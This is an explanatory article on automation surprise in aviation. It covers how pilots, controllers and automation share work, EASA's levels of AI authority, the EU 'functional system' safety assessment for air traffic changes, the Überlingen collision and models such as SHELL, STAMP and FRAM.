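# Automation Surprise and the Functional System of People, Procedures and Equipment in Aviation AI

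## How pilots, controllers and automation share the work

Two pilots fly an airliner, mostly by giving targets to computers that move the controls. A succession of air traffic controllers keeps it separated from other aircraft, using computers that track traffic and warn of conflicts. Occasionally the automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect, which specialists call an automation surprise. European air traffic management analyses safety for the functional system as a whole, meaning its people, procedures and equipment. Developers are now adding artificial intelligence to the equipment.

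### In the cockpit

The autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to reach and hold targets that the pilots choose, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. The autothrottle adjusts engine power in the same way. Pilots can set these targets one at a time on a panel below the windscreen, or leave most of them to the flight management system. This computer stores the route and the aircraft's performance data, calculates a path to the destination and sends the autopilot the targets for that path. The crew load the route before departure and update it in flight whenever a controller changes the plan.

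The automation's mode determines how it responds to a target the pilot sets, so the same input can produce different flight paths. Suppose a pilot dials in a higher speed during a descent. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses the pitch of the nose to hold the chosen rate of descent and the autothrottle controls speed, so the engines add power and the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate. In an idle-thrust descent mode, the engines stay at idle and the autopilot controls speed with pitch, so the nose drops and the aircraft descends faster.

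Pilots select many modes themselves, but others engage automatically. When an aircraft climbing in vertical speed mode nears its selected altitude, the autopilot changes to an altitude capture mode and then to altitude hold without pilot input. These changes appear on the flight mode annunciator, a strip along the top of each pilot's main flight display. It shows the active modes for thrust, lateral path and vertical path as abbreviations of a few letters, with armed modes (those that will take effect when some condition is met) in another colour. On many aircraft types, a box appears around a new entry for about ten seconds.

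The two pilots divide the work by role, and the captain and first officer usually swap roles from one flight to the next. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the automation. The pilot monitoring handles the radio and the checklists, watches the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. Many airlines also require pilots to call out mode changes, because the small label that shows the mode is easy to miss.

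### In the control room

A controller manages a sector, a defined block of airspace. In European en-route centres, two controllers commonly share one. The executive controller talks to the aircraft, and the planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors how flights will enter and leave. Controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances, which authorise specific actions such as climbing to 35,000 feet or flying direct to a waypoint. The pilot reads the clearance back while the controller listens for mistakes. A pilot then uses a knob or keypad to enter the new target into the autopilot or flight management system, and the aircraft responds.

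The purpose of this shared work is to maintain separation, the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. For en-route traffic under radar, this is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough.

Two automatic warnings back up the controller's judgement, and they go to different people. Short-term conflict alert runs on the ground. It projects radar tracks forward, typically by up to about two minutes, and warns the controller if two aircraft seem likely to come too close, but it doesn't propose a solution. Simpler versions also ignore clearances, so an aircraft that is about to level off as instructed can still trigger an alert.

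The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) operates aboard the aircraft without ground equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the threat persists, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, some 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. Two equipped aircraft coordinate by data link so that their manoeuvres do not conflict. International rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must stop directing that aircraft's path once the crew report the advisory. In most control rooms the controller learns of the advisory from the crew's radio report, so for a few seconds the controller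 can be giving instructions that the crew are no longer supposed to follow.

### Supervising the automation

A pilot in cruise exercises supervisory control, a term known mainly through Thomas Sheridan's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A computer runs the continuous control loop, while a person sets its goals, watches the results and steps in when necessary. Air traffic controllers fit this description less well, because they still find most conflicts and choose most solutions themselves.

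Intervening effectively depends on situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. In an automated cockpit, the automation is one of those elements. A pilot who knows the altitude, speed and terrain but mistakes the automation's mode will project the wrong flight path.

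Designers deciding which tasks to automate had an early method, which was to compare people with machines. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace it to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who proposed in 1951 to list a system's essential functions and ask which of them people should perform and which machines should. Later writers nicknamed the result MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

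The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve. As Hollnagel and Dekker restate the argument, the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave behind the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without much support for doing them. The operator also has to check that the automation is doing its job properly, even though it was introduced because it did that job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator.

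Loss of practice makes this worse. Operators who don't use their manual skills gradually lose them, along with their working knowledge of what a healthy process looks like. A pilot who takes over in an emergency needs more than ordinary skill, but the autopilot may have done most of the ordinary flying for months. Monitoring a reliable machine is also hard. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Aviation's main remedy is recurrent simulator training, which works best for failures that the course designers anticipated.

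Accident rates fell over the decades in which automation spread, so none of this means that automation has made flying more dangerous. Bainbridge's argument is about what work remains for the operator and under what conditions. Hollnagel and Dekker go further, arguing that people constantly adjust what they do to fill the gap between work as designers imagined it and work as it is, and that systems function because of this variability. A designer who tries to remove this variability may remove something the rest of the system relies on.

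Endsley has since listed a set of ironies for AI, and Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) cite two of them in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. The first is that more intelligent AI is also more obscure, so people are less able to judge its limits and when to use it. The second is that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how far to trust it.

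### EASA's AI levels

Regulators needed more than a choice between person and machine, so in March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a graded scheme in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The scheme starts from a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides automatable work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. EASA adds authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The table also includes Level 0, which is not in Issue 02.

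| Level | What the AI-based system does | End user's authority | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an end user or any link to a decision | Does not arise | Background processing of sensor data |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports the end user in acquiring and analysing information | Full | A camera-based system that gives landing guidance |
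| 1B: human assistance | Supports the end user's choice between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, with the end user directing its decisions | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for approach |
| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot |
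| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it when necessary for safety | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | A cargo drone whose flight nobody oversees |

The examples for 1B to 3A come from EASA. The trade news service AIN (2024) illustrated 1A with a product of the Swiss company Daedalean. The cargo drone is only an illustration, because EASA had left the exact line between 3A and 3B for later guidance.

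A system's level is fixed by the most the system can do, even if users mostly use it for less, and in doubtful cases the applicant must assume the higher level. Issue 02 classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventional autopilot has no AI level, although it acts on the aircraft far more than a Level 1 advisory tool does. The scale measures only authority, so a 1B tool is still 1B even if nobody can make sense of its suggestions. "Full" authority at 2A means that the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The level does not show whether a pilot on a busy approach has the time and information to do so.

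Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA released for comment on 3 June 2026, mostly adds to the existing scheme. EASA (2026) described new guidance on Level 3, including operations in which the human end user is remote or absent, and an extension to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, lists the same six sub-levels from 1A to 3B, with Level 0 beneath them. Level 1 differs from Level 0 by involving direct contact with an end user. According to the essay, the draft also applies the phrase "human-AI teaming" to 2B, whereas Issue 02 applied it to all of Level 2, and introduces delegated oversight for Level 3, in which an independent system emulates human oversight.

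EASA (2026) made the same main point in a later paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors. It gave four levels, 0 to 3, and attributed them to its 2023 AI Roadmap. Proposed Issue 03 is draft guidance, not law, and its consultation closed on 12 August.

### What is in use now

In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that no AI-based system with a medium level of automation was in use in aviation operations, and that AI for the cockpit and the air traffic operations room was at the research and development stage.

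The second of those statements went out of date within three months. On 21 September the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI-based tool called SMART over Washington, DC. It looks for more efficient routes ahead of time, and controllers make the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). By mid-November the FAA was extending the $875 million system to all 22 of its air traffic control centres. Its advice had by then contributed to new routes for 180 flights, with average savings for each of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which cites Ars Technica. These figures measure efficiency. To judge the risk of surprise, it would be more useful to know how often controllers rejected a proposed route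 or could not see the reason for it.

Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reports that Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about using the tool at Washington's airports, but that a conversation with the FAA's administrator eased some of his worries.

SMART looks like Level 1B in EASA's classification, which the FAA does not use, because the software proposes and people decide. Whether it also disproves the first statement by Stroeve and colleagues depends on where "medium" begins. If it begins at EASA's Level 2, where a system carries out actions itself, the statement stands. But they had no live medium-level system to study, so they chose as their test case an assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft, which is also a form of advice. By that standard, SMART comes close to being a medium-level system.

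Cockpit AI is further behind. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI Days in Cologne in September, helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The system was a demonstration and was not in airline service. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, points to runway-overrun warning systems as the first candidates for European certification, followed by traffic detection.

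The rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan notes that the agency had yet to publish its responses by September. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that certified systems may not keep learning while in operation. Developers must train them offline and introduce new versions through a controlled process. A controller's tool would therefore not alter its own behaviour between shifts, although an update could still change what it recommends.

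People in aviation disagree about how far up the scale the industry should go. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions itself. There may be time to settle the disagreement. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and puts Level 3B at 2050.

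## The functional system: people, procedures and equipment assessed together

EASA's levels classify a single AI-based system by how much authority it has. Before a European air traffic control provider can put such a system into service, it has to assess the larger functional system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), which has applied since January 2020, defines this as "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, including hardware and software" that is "organised to perform a function within the context of" air traffic management, air navigation services and related network functions.

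People, procedures and equipment belong to the same functional system when they perform a function together. A radar, the software that turns its echoes into tracks, the controllers who watch the tracks, the technicians who maintain the radar and the rules for what to do when it fails all belong to one functional system, because together they keep aircraft apart. Pilots and their aircraft are outside the system and belong to the context in which the provider delivers its service.

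The idea is older than the regulation. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, began drafting a safety assessment method in 1996. Its *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006) covers "people, equipment and procedures and their interactions", both within the system and with its environment. The three stages of the method assess how safe the system needs to be, whether the proposed design can be that safe, and whether the system is that safe once built.

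EUROCONTROL started from standards for certifying aircraft systems and equipment, and had to adapt them to cover people and procedures. Its version of the system could include airborne components, whereas the later legal definition leaves their inclusion to the context. It excluded organisation and management because it held that a provider's general safety management should cover them. Both boundaries matter in the accident described below.

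### How a provider assesses a change

The definition is used in ATS.OR.205, a rule that applies when a provider of air traffic services notifies its authority of a change to its functional system. *Human factors integration in ATM change management* (2022), by EGHD, a group that advises the European Commission on the human side of air traffic management, collects 11 changes that the group's members experienced first-hand. One of them predates the regulation but shows what the rule's steps are for. In 2013, a provider upgraded a radar, and the developers assumed that this would not affect operations. The upgrade degraded the controllers' short-term conflict alert. Controllers lost trust in the alert and used it less, and the provider needed three months to fix the problem.

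The provider begins by defining the scope of the change. The scope covers the equipment, procedures and people that will change, and how they interact with each other, the rest of the functional system and the context. It also covers the life cycle of the change, including the switch-over, and any planned degraded modes, which are ways of running the service while something is out of action.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017), the official guidance on the rule, explains how to determine the scope. The provider lists the components that will change and adds any whose behaviour those components might directly affect. It then looks for indirect effects, through new interactions or through the environment, and repeats the search until it finds no more components. For the radar upgrade, the developers stopped at the radar, but the search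 should have continued to the conflict alert that uses the radar's tracks and then to the controller who acts on the alert.

EASA points out that if controllers train on a new system before it arrives, they may start to expect alerts to look different while they are still working with the old one. The provider may have to treat this transition period as a separate stage of the change.

The provider next has to identify hazards, in normal operation as well as in failures. A hazard is "any condition, event, or circumstance which could induce a harmful effect". EASA's list of possible sources includes the timing and wording of messages between people and machines. It also includes nuisance alerts, such as a conflict alert that keeps sounding when there is no conflict, even though the alert may be working as designed. The provider can leave out hazards that are not credible.

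The provider then sets safety criteria, the tests used to decide whether the change is acceptable. Each criterion must express a level of safety risk or another measure related to risk. Meeting the criteria should mean that the functional system will be at least as safe as before. If it will be less safe, the provider can still justify the change by arguing that future improvements will offset a temporary loss of safety, or that a permanent loss has other benefits, as long as the change does not create an unacceptable risk.

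In the risk analysis, the provider estimates how often each hazard might occur, how it could lead to an accident and how severe the accident would be. When the change affects how people think and work, those numbers may not exist. EASA gives the example of a control tower that switches from paper to electronic flight strips, which controllers use to keep track of each flight. Handling a paper strip helps a controller distinguish what has happened from what might happen. Paper strips also have a feel, a sound and a social side that a screen lacks. Nobody knows how many accidents losing these would cause.

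EASA therefore allows the provider to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the change affects and that affects risk. For electronic strips, one proxy is head-down time, because controllers can't look out of the window while they are looking at strips. The provider can have controllers handle the same traffic with paper and electronic strips in a simulator, and measure the difference in head-down time with cameras and eye-trackers. The criterion might be that head-down time does not increase significantly.

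Proxies make the final judgement less exact. In another of EASA's examples, the blades of a new wind farm cause flicker at the edge of tower controllers' vision. Darker glass reduces the flicker but also makes aircraft harder to see, and in the imagined simulation even the best tint leaves controllers making more errors than before. The provider could compensate by improving its radar. But it cannot combine the lower collision risk and the higher error rate into a single total, so EASA accepts that the case for going ahead may be convincing but subjective.

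If the change fails its criteria, the provider must abandon it or reduce the risk further. If the provider adds a mitigation, such as extra training or a new procedure, it must repeat the parts of the assessment that the mitigation affects. The provider then verifies that the assessment matched the scope and that the change meets the criteria. It also specifies what it will monitor to show that the service stays safe. In the radar case, a record of how often controllers acted on alerts might have revealed the problem early.

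The provider sets this out in a safety case, a documented argument that the criteria are right and that the changed system will meet them and keep meeting them. The provider can choose its own method, but EASA warns that following a recognised method does not guarantee a good result.

### Why assess the combination?

The argument for assessing people, procedures and equipment together is that harm arises in the service a provider delivers, that this service depends on how they interact, and that each component can meet its specifications while the combination fails.

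It is mostly true that equipment causes harm only when people use it. A badly calibrated radar on a test bench endangers nobody until a controller uses it to separate aircraft. The regulation reflects this by requiring only providers of air traffic services to assess safety risk. A company that supplies them with radar data makes a narrower "safety support assessment", which shows that its service behaves as specified.

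EGHD describes a control tower that cut its staff in 2010. The controllers then worked longer hours, which led to reports of depression, car accidents and family problems. Those harms count even if every flight lands safely. Whether a poor service causes an accident also depends on traffic, weather and luck, so it can run for years without one. An accident-free record is therefore weak evidence that people, procedures and equipment work well together.

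Interactions matter in air traffic control, where a clearance has no effect until a pilot hears and acts on it, but they matter more for some changes than for others. A provider that swaps one power supply for an equivalent may need to check little else, and EASA's guidance allows it to ignore parts of a system that it can isolate from the change. But people can be wrong about what is isolated. In 2012, according to EGHD, one provider closed a regional office that handled flight plans and moved the work to a central one. The change looked "relatively simple", but afterwards controllers could no longer access the flight plans, and the service remained degraded for 15 months.

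The radar upgrade supports the remaining premise, that sound components can combine badly. EGHD traces the problem to a false assumption about the rest of the system and reports no fault in the radar. A sceptic could reply that the radar's specification was incomplete, and that a test of the radar would have caught the problem if the specification had included a requirement not to degrade conflict alert.

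EASA's guidance comes close to the sceptic's position. Nobody can test a whole air traffic service thoroughly enough to be confident in it, so EASA tells providers to divide the system into parts, set safety requirements for each part, test the parts and then check larger and larger assemblies. Meeting all these requirements ensures that the system meets its safety criteria only if the requirements are complete and correct.

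The strongest argument for assessing people, procedures and equipment together is that doing so shows what requirements each component needs. For example, someone has to look at the radar, the conflict alert and the controller together to know that the radar needs a requirement about the alert. Once the requirements are right, engineers can do much of the checking one component at a time. Rules adopted in 2023 on certifying air traffic management equipment fit this division of labour, because a certificate can show that equipment meets its specification, while the provider still has to assess the change to its own service.

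### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The wreckage fell near Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events second by second.

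Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and under the control of the Zurich centre, run by the Swiss company Skyguide. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision. Management had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller was acting as executive controller, planning controller and supervisor, helped by an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. Then a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen. Neither controller had known about it when the break began, and handling it meant moving between two workstations that used different radio frequencies.

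Maintenance that night had also weakened the centre's safeguards. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), Skyguide confirmed that its conflict alert went down for maintenance at about 11 p.m. local time. This was about half an hour before the collision. Only the visual warning was missing, and the centre's computer could still generate an audible one. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out of service too.

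The table follows BFU's timings.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | Conflict alert sounds at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre. Twelve seconds later, controllers there begin trying to phone Zurich. |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | TCAS issues a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot is already starting down, and the Boeing begins to descend about two seconds later. |
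| 32 | Zurich's computer generates an audible conflict alert. Nobody in the control room hears it. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS issues an "increase climb" advisory to the Tupolev, which is still descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have passed below a level Boeing, and under the TCAS plan, it would have passed above a descending one. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

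Procedures should have settled which instruction took priority. Both crews had received TCAS training, but BFU found that the rules from international and national authorities and the instructions from the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguity in the international rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

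An analyst who looked only at the equipment would have missed most of this. TCAS detected the threat on both aircraft and issued compatible advisories. Karlsruhe's alert sounded with more than two minutes to spare. Zurich's audible alert also worked, and later checks found no malfunction. The analyst would certainly have flagged the missing visual alert and the dead telephone lines, but on paper there were still backups: an audible alert, a second controller and a neighbouring centre that could see both aircraft.

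The audible alert sounded in a room where one controller was handling two workstations while the second controller was in a lounge, out of earshot. Karlsruhe's controllers tried to phone Zurich 11 times without getting through. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach, before acting outside their own area. Each backup depended on something an equipment inspection would not cover.

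The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The BFU also named three systemic causes: TCAS was poorly integrated into aviation, management did not keep all open workstations staffed at night, and management had long tolerated one controller working alone. The BFU did not list the maintenance work among these causes, although that work removed defences that might have helped.

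Assessing the functional system might not have prevented the accident. A duty to assess helps only if the provider carries it out well. Skyguide had adopted a safety policy in October 2001 that promised to assess changes to its systems, operations and procedures, but FlightGlobal reports that it later accepted criticism that it was not operating its safety management properly.

Under today's legal definition, the two crews, their TCAS units and the Karlsruhe centre would all be outside Skyguide's functional system. ATS.OR.205 does cover the system's interactions with its context, and EASA's guidance lists misunderstandings between air and ground as a source of hazards. But the rule applies when a provider changes its own functional system, and airlines fitted TCAS because governments required it. It is therefore unclear whether any one provider would have had to assess how the new equipment,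 the crews and the controllers would work together.

### SHELL, joint cognitive systems, STAMP and FRAM

Safety researchers have developed other ways of studying people and equipment together, which are easy to confuse with the functional system.

SHELL models one person's working situation. The psychologist Elwyn Edwards proposed the original version in 1972, and Frank Hawkins, a pilot, later developed it. The letters stand for software (which here includes procedures and rules), hardware, environment and two kinds of "liveware", the person at the centre and the other people. The analyst looks at how well the central person fits with everything else. With the Zurich controller at the centre, the analyst would examine the two workstations and the absent colleague. A functional system also includes links between machines, such as the one between the upgraded radar and the conflict alert, which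 SHELL does not cover.

A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines that together keep a process under control. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the idea in the early 1980s. The system's boundary depends on who and what takes part in the control, regardless of their organisation. At Überlingen, the joint cognitive system keeping the two aircraft apart would include both crews, both TCAS units and the controller, so it would cross the regulation's line between a provider and its context. Controllers also use the term. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) comes from a group within the international controllers' federation that has drafted guidance on machine learning and AI.

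STAMP, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst draws a control structure, a hierarchy that can run from legislators down to the aircraft. At each level, a person, organisation or machine sends commands downwards and receives feedback. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the process within safe limits. STAMP suits Überlingen well because TCAS and the controller were both directing the same aircraft, and the controller's only feedback about the TCAS advisories was a radio call he did not hear. The definition of a functional system covers what a provider should include but not who directs whom, so a control structure can be a useful part of the assessment.

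The regulation uses "function" to mean the purpose of the whole combination, while Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) uses it to mean an individual activity, such as monitoring a sector or answering a telephone. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then looks at how everyday variations in several activities can reinforce one another. At Zurich, for example, a resting colleague, a late arrival and a telephone outage might each have been manageable on another night.

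These four are ways of thinking about a system, while the functional system mainly sets out what a provider must assess before making a change. Because the regulation prescribes no method, a provider could use any of the four for that assessment.

### Is the unit too wide, and does it treat people as parts?

Everything in air traffic management seems to connect to everything else, so a provider that keeps following interactions might never finish its assessment. Under the rule, the provider limits this work by assessing one change at a time, ignoring hazards that are not credible, using proxies where it cannot calculate risk and testing the system in manageable parts.

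These limits make the analysis possible, but they rely on judgement. The search for affected components ends when nobody can think of another one, and the developers of the radar upgrade did not think of any. In practice, stopping too early seems a bigger danger than never stopping. EGHD concludes from that case that staff who expect a change to affect them should be able to raise their concerns with the project team.

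Stopping early can also be expensive. EGHD cites a 1999 EUROCONTROL estimate that a design change costs 60 to 100 times as much after delivery as it does while engineers are still defining the system. EUROCONTROL produced the estimate to make a business case for human factors work, so the exact multiple deserves some caution.

The complaint that the functional system treats people as parts is stronger. The definition lists "human resources" between procedures and equipment. EASA's examples of safety requirements for people include acceptable workload, but also accuracy, response times and reliability, which could equally describe a machine. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems function because people adjust their work, and requirements like these risk treating such adjustments as failures. For example, a controller who deals with something more urgent first could fail a requirement to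 answer an alert within ten seconds.

In its guidance, EASA tells providers to consider "the unwritten ways of operating", but lists them only as a source of hazards. The night of the collision shows why that is one-sided. An informal arrangement let one controller in Zurich rest and left the other working alone. Meanwhile, controllers in Karlsruhe who were not responsible for either aircraft spotted the danger and spent more than a minute trying to pass on a warning by phone. An assessment that looked only for human error would have included the resting controller but overlooked the attempt to warn Zurich.

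This is a good reason to write better requirements for people and to ask what they contribute as well as how they fail, but not to leave them out. An assessment without them would have to assume that someone will always be there to notice and correct a problem. Safety assessments of aircraft equipment already rely on similar assumptions about pilots.

### A safety perspective on people

Including people in a safety assessment does not guarantee that anyone designs the work to suit them. The section of the regulation's Annex IV headed "specific human factors requirements" covers only psychoactive substances, stress, fatigue and rosters. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, EASA says these subjects are largely irrelevant to AI systems and cannot be a basis for human factors requirements for AI. EASA also concedes that ATS.OR.205 requires providers to assess how a change affects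 people "from a safety perspective, not necessarily from a human factors perspective".

In another of EGHD's cases, an airport introduced a new function in 2022 for calculating when aircraft should start their engines. The data were unreliable, so tower controllers had to check the calculations by hand, and in busy periods they ignored the function. The supervisor had to restrict traffic, which cut capacity by 40%, and the provider eventually switched the function off. EGHD records a loss of capacity but no loss of safety. The change could have passed a safety assessment, provided that controllers could fall back on manual work and traffic restrictions. A human factors assessment would have examined whether controllers could rely on the function and how much extra work it would give them. Those questions matter just as much for an AI tool whose advice controllers cannot easily check.

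Seven of EGHD's 11 cases involved problems with human performance. Members chose the cases from their own experience, and the group was looking for lessons, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often changes go wrong. The cases do show that such problems continued well after EUROCONTROL published a method that covered people. EGHD worries that readers without human factors training may think a safety assessment is enough, and suggests that the regulation explicitly require providers to consider human factors throughout a change.

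For now, EASA refers developers of AI for air traffic management to existing material, including the human performance assessment process from SESAR, Europe's air traffic management research programme. It has also written human factors objectives for AI, as guidance, not law. The existing guidance on ATS.OR.205 may also need changes, and EASA singles out the parts on software assurance and on monitoring a change once it is in service.

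## What an automation surprise is and how it is explained

A safety assessment that includes people has to consider what happens when they misunderstand the equipment. Researchers have studied this problem in cockpits mainly as automation surprise. Pilots tend to describe it with questions. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists several, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

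Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings set out the idea of automation surprise in a 1997 handbook chapter. In a report for NASA a year later, Woods and Sarter described situations in which crews "are surprised by actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system", meaning the autopilot and the other automation that flies the aircraft. A slightly broader definition, covering any automation that doesn't behave as its user expects, also works in a control room.

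### How a surprise develops

An automation surprise begins before anyone notices it. The crew may make a wrong entry, or one that would be right in another mode. Or the automation may change mode by itself because of its internal logic, its sensor readings or something the pilot entered earlier. Either way, what the crew believe the automation is doing no longer matches what it is set up to do.

The mismatch can last because the aircraft may fly the same path for a while either way. For example, an aircraft in cruise flies level whether or not the flight management system is ready to start the descent. The difference appears in the flight path only when the aircraft reaches the planned descent point and stays level. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover the mismatch from what the aircraft does, and seldom from the displays that show the automation's state. By then they may have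 little time to recover.

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, users have gaps in their mental models (their understanding of how it behaves), and the feedback about what it is doing and will do next is weak.

Automation can surprise a crew even if they entered everything correctly. Suppose ice or engine trouble makes an aircraft tend to roll. The autopilot compensates without alerting the crew, using more and more control as the problem grows, until it reaches its limit. The pilots then suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human pilot would probably have mentioned that it was getting harder to keep the wings level.

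Most surprises end harmlessly. Woods and Sarter used the term "going sour" for the rare sequence in which a minor problem grows into a serious one through a series of small misunderstandings between the crew and the automation. As the problem grows, the crew have more to monitor and discuss, so any extra work the automation creates comes when they have the least attention to spare.

### Mode error, startle and other related problems

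Several other terms describe causes or effects of automation surprise, but each can also occur without one.

| Term | Meaning | Example without an automation surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode error | An action that suits the mode the user believes is active but not the one that is | A pilot enters a target in the wrong mode but corrects it before the aircraft responds |
| Startle | A fast physical reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus | Lightning strikes an aircraft that is flying through a thunderstorm |
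| Loss of situation awareness | Failure to perceive, understand or project what matters in the situation | A crew flying by hand lose track of nearby high ground |
| Being out of the loop | Having been passive for so long that it is hard to notice a problem and take over | A pilot watches the autopilot for hours and nothing goes wrong |
| Over-reliance | Following or trusting automation more than its performance in the situation warrants | A controller accepts advice without checking it, and the advice happens to be right |

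A mode error is a wrong action by the pilot, and the surprise comes when the automation responds to it. An automatic mode change can cause the same surprise even when the pilot has done nothing wrong.

Startle and surprise are different responses, although pilots use the words interchangeably. Landman (2019), in *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, describes startle as a reflex whose first measurable signs appear 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. Surprise is a slower response to something unexpected that is, at least briefly, hard to explain. An aircraft that quietly flies through its target altitude can surprise a pilot without startling them.

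Automation can also surprise a pilot who is actively flying the aircraft. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) describes a captain who meant to disconnect the autothrottle on approach but pressed the nearby go-around button, which tells the automation to abandon the landing. The engines went to full power and the nose rose. The aircraft gained 600 to 700 feet before the captain disconnected the automation. The captain was fully involved in flying, and nothing in the account suggests that the captain trusted the automation too much.

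### Three hard cases

The first hard case is automation that works as designed. In a Dutch survey, a pilot explained that if the crew program a new approach when the aircraft is already on the approach, it can turn back towards the point where the approach began. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, quote the pilot as saying that the reason is clear but "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". This counts as an automation surprise because the definition depends on what the user expected. Even if a manufacturer is right that its system performed as designed, the user may still have been surprised. However, the definition covers both a moment's puzzlement and a fatal confusion, so a count of surprises is a poor measure of danger unless it also records what happened next.

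A failure is not an automation surprise if the crew expect it, as when they expect turbulence to disconnect the autopilot and it does. One case collected by Rankin and colleagues is less clear. After a night take-off, an autopilot disengaged about five seconds after the crew engaged it, and did so again each time they tried. The first disconnection surprised them. By the last attempt they may well have expected it, but they still could not explain it, so they returned to the airport. A faulty sensor had probably kept the aircraft's systems in ground mode.

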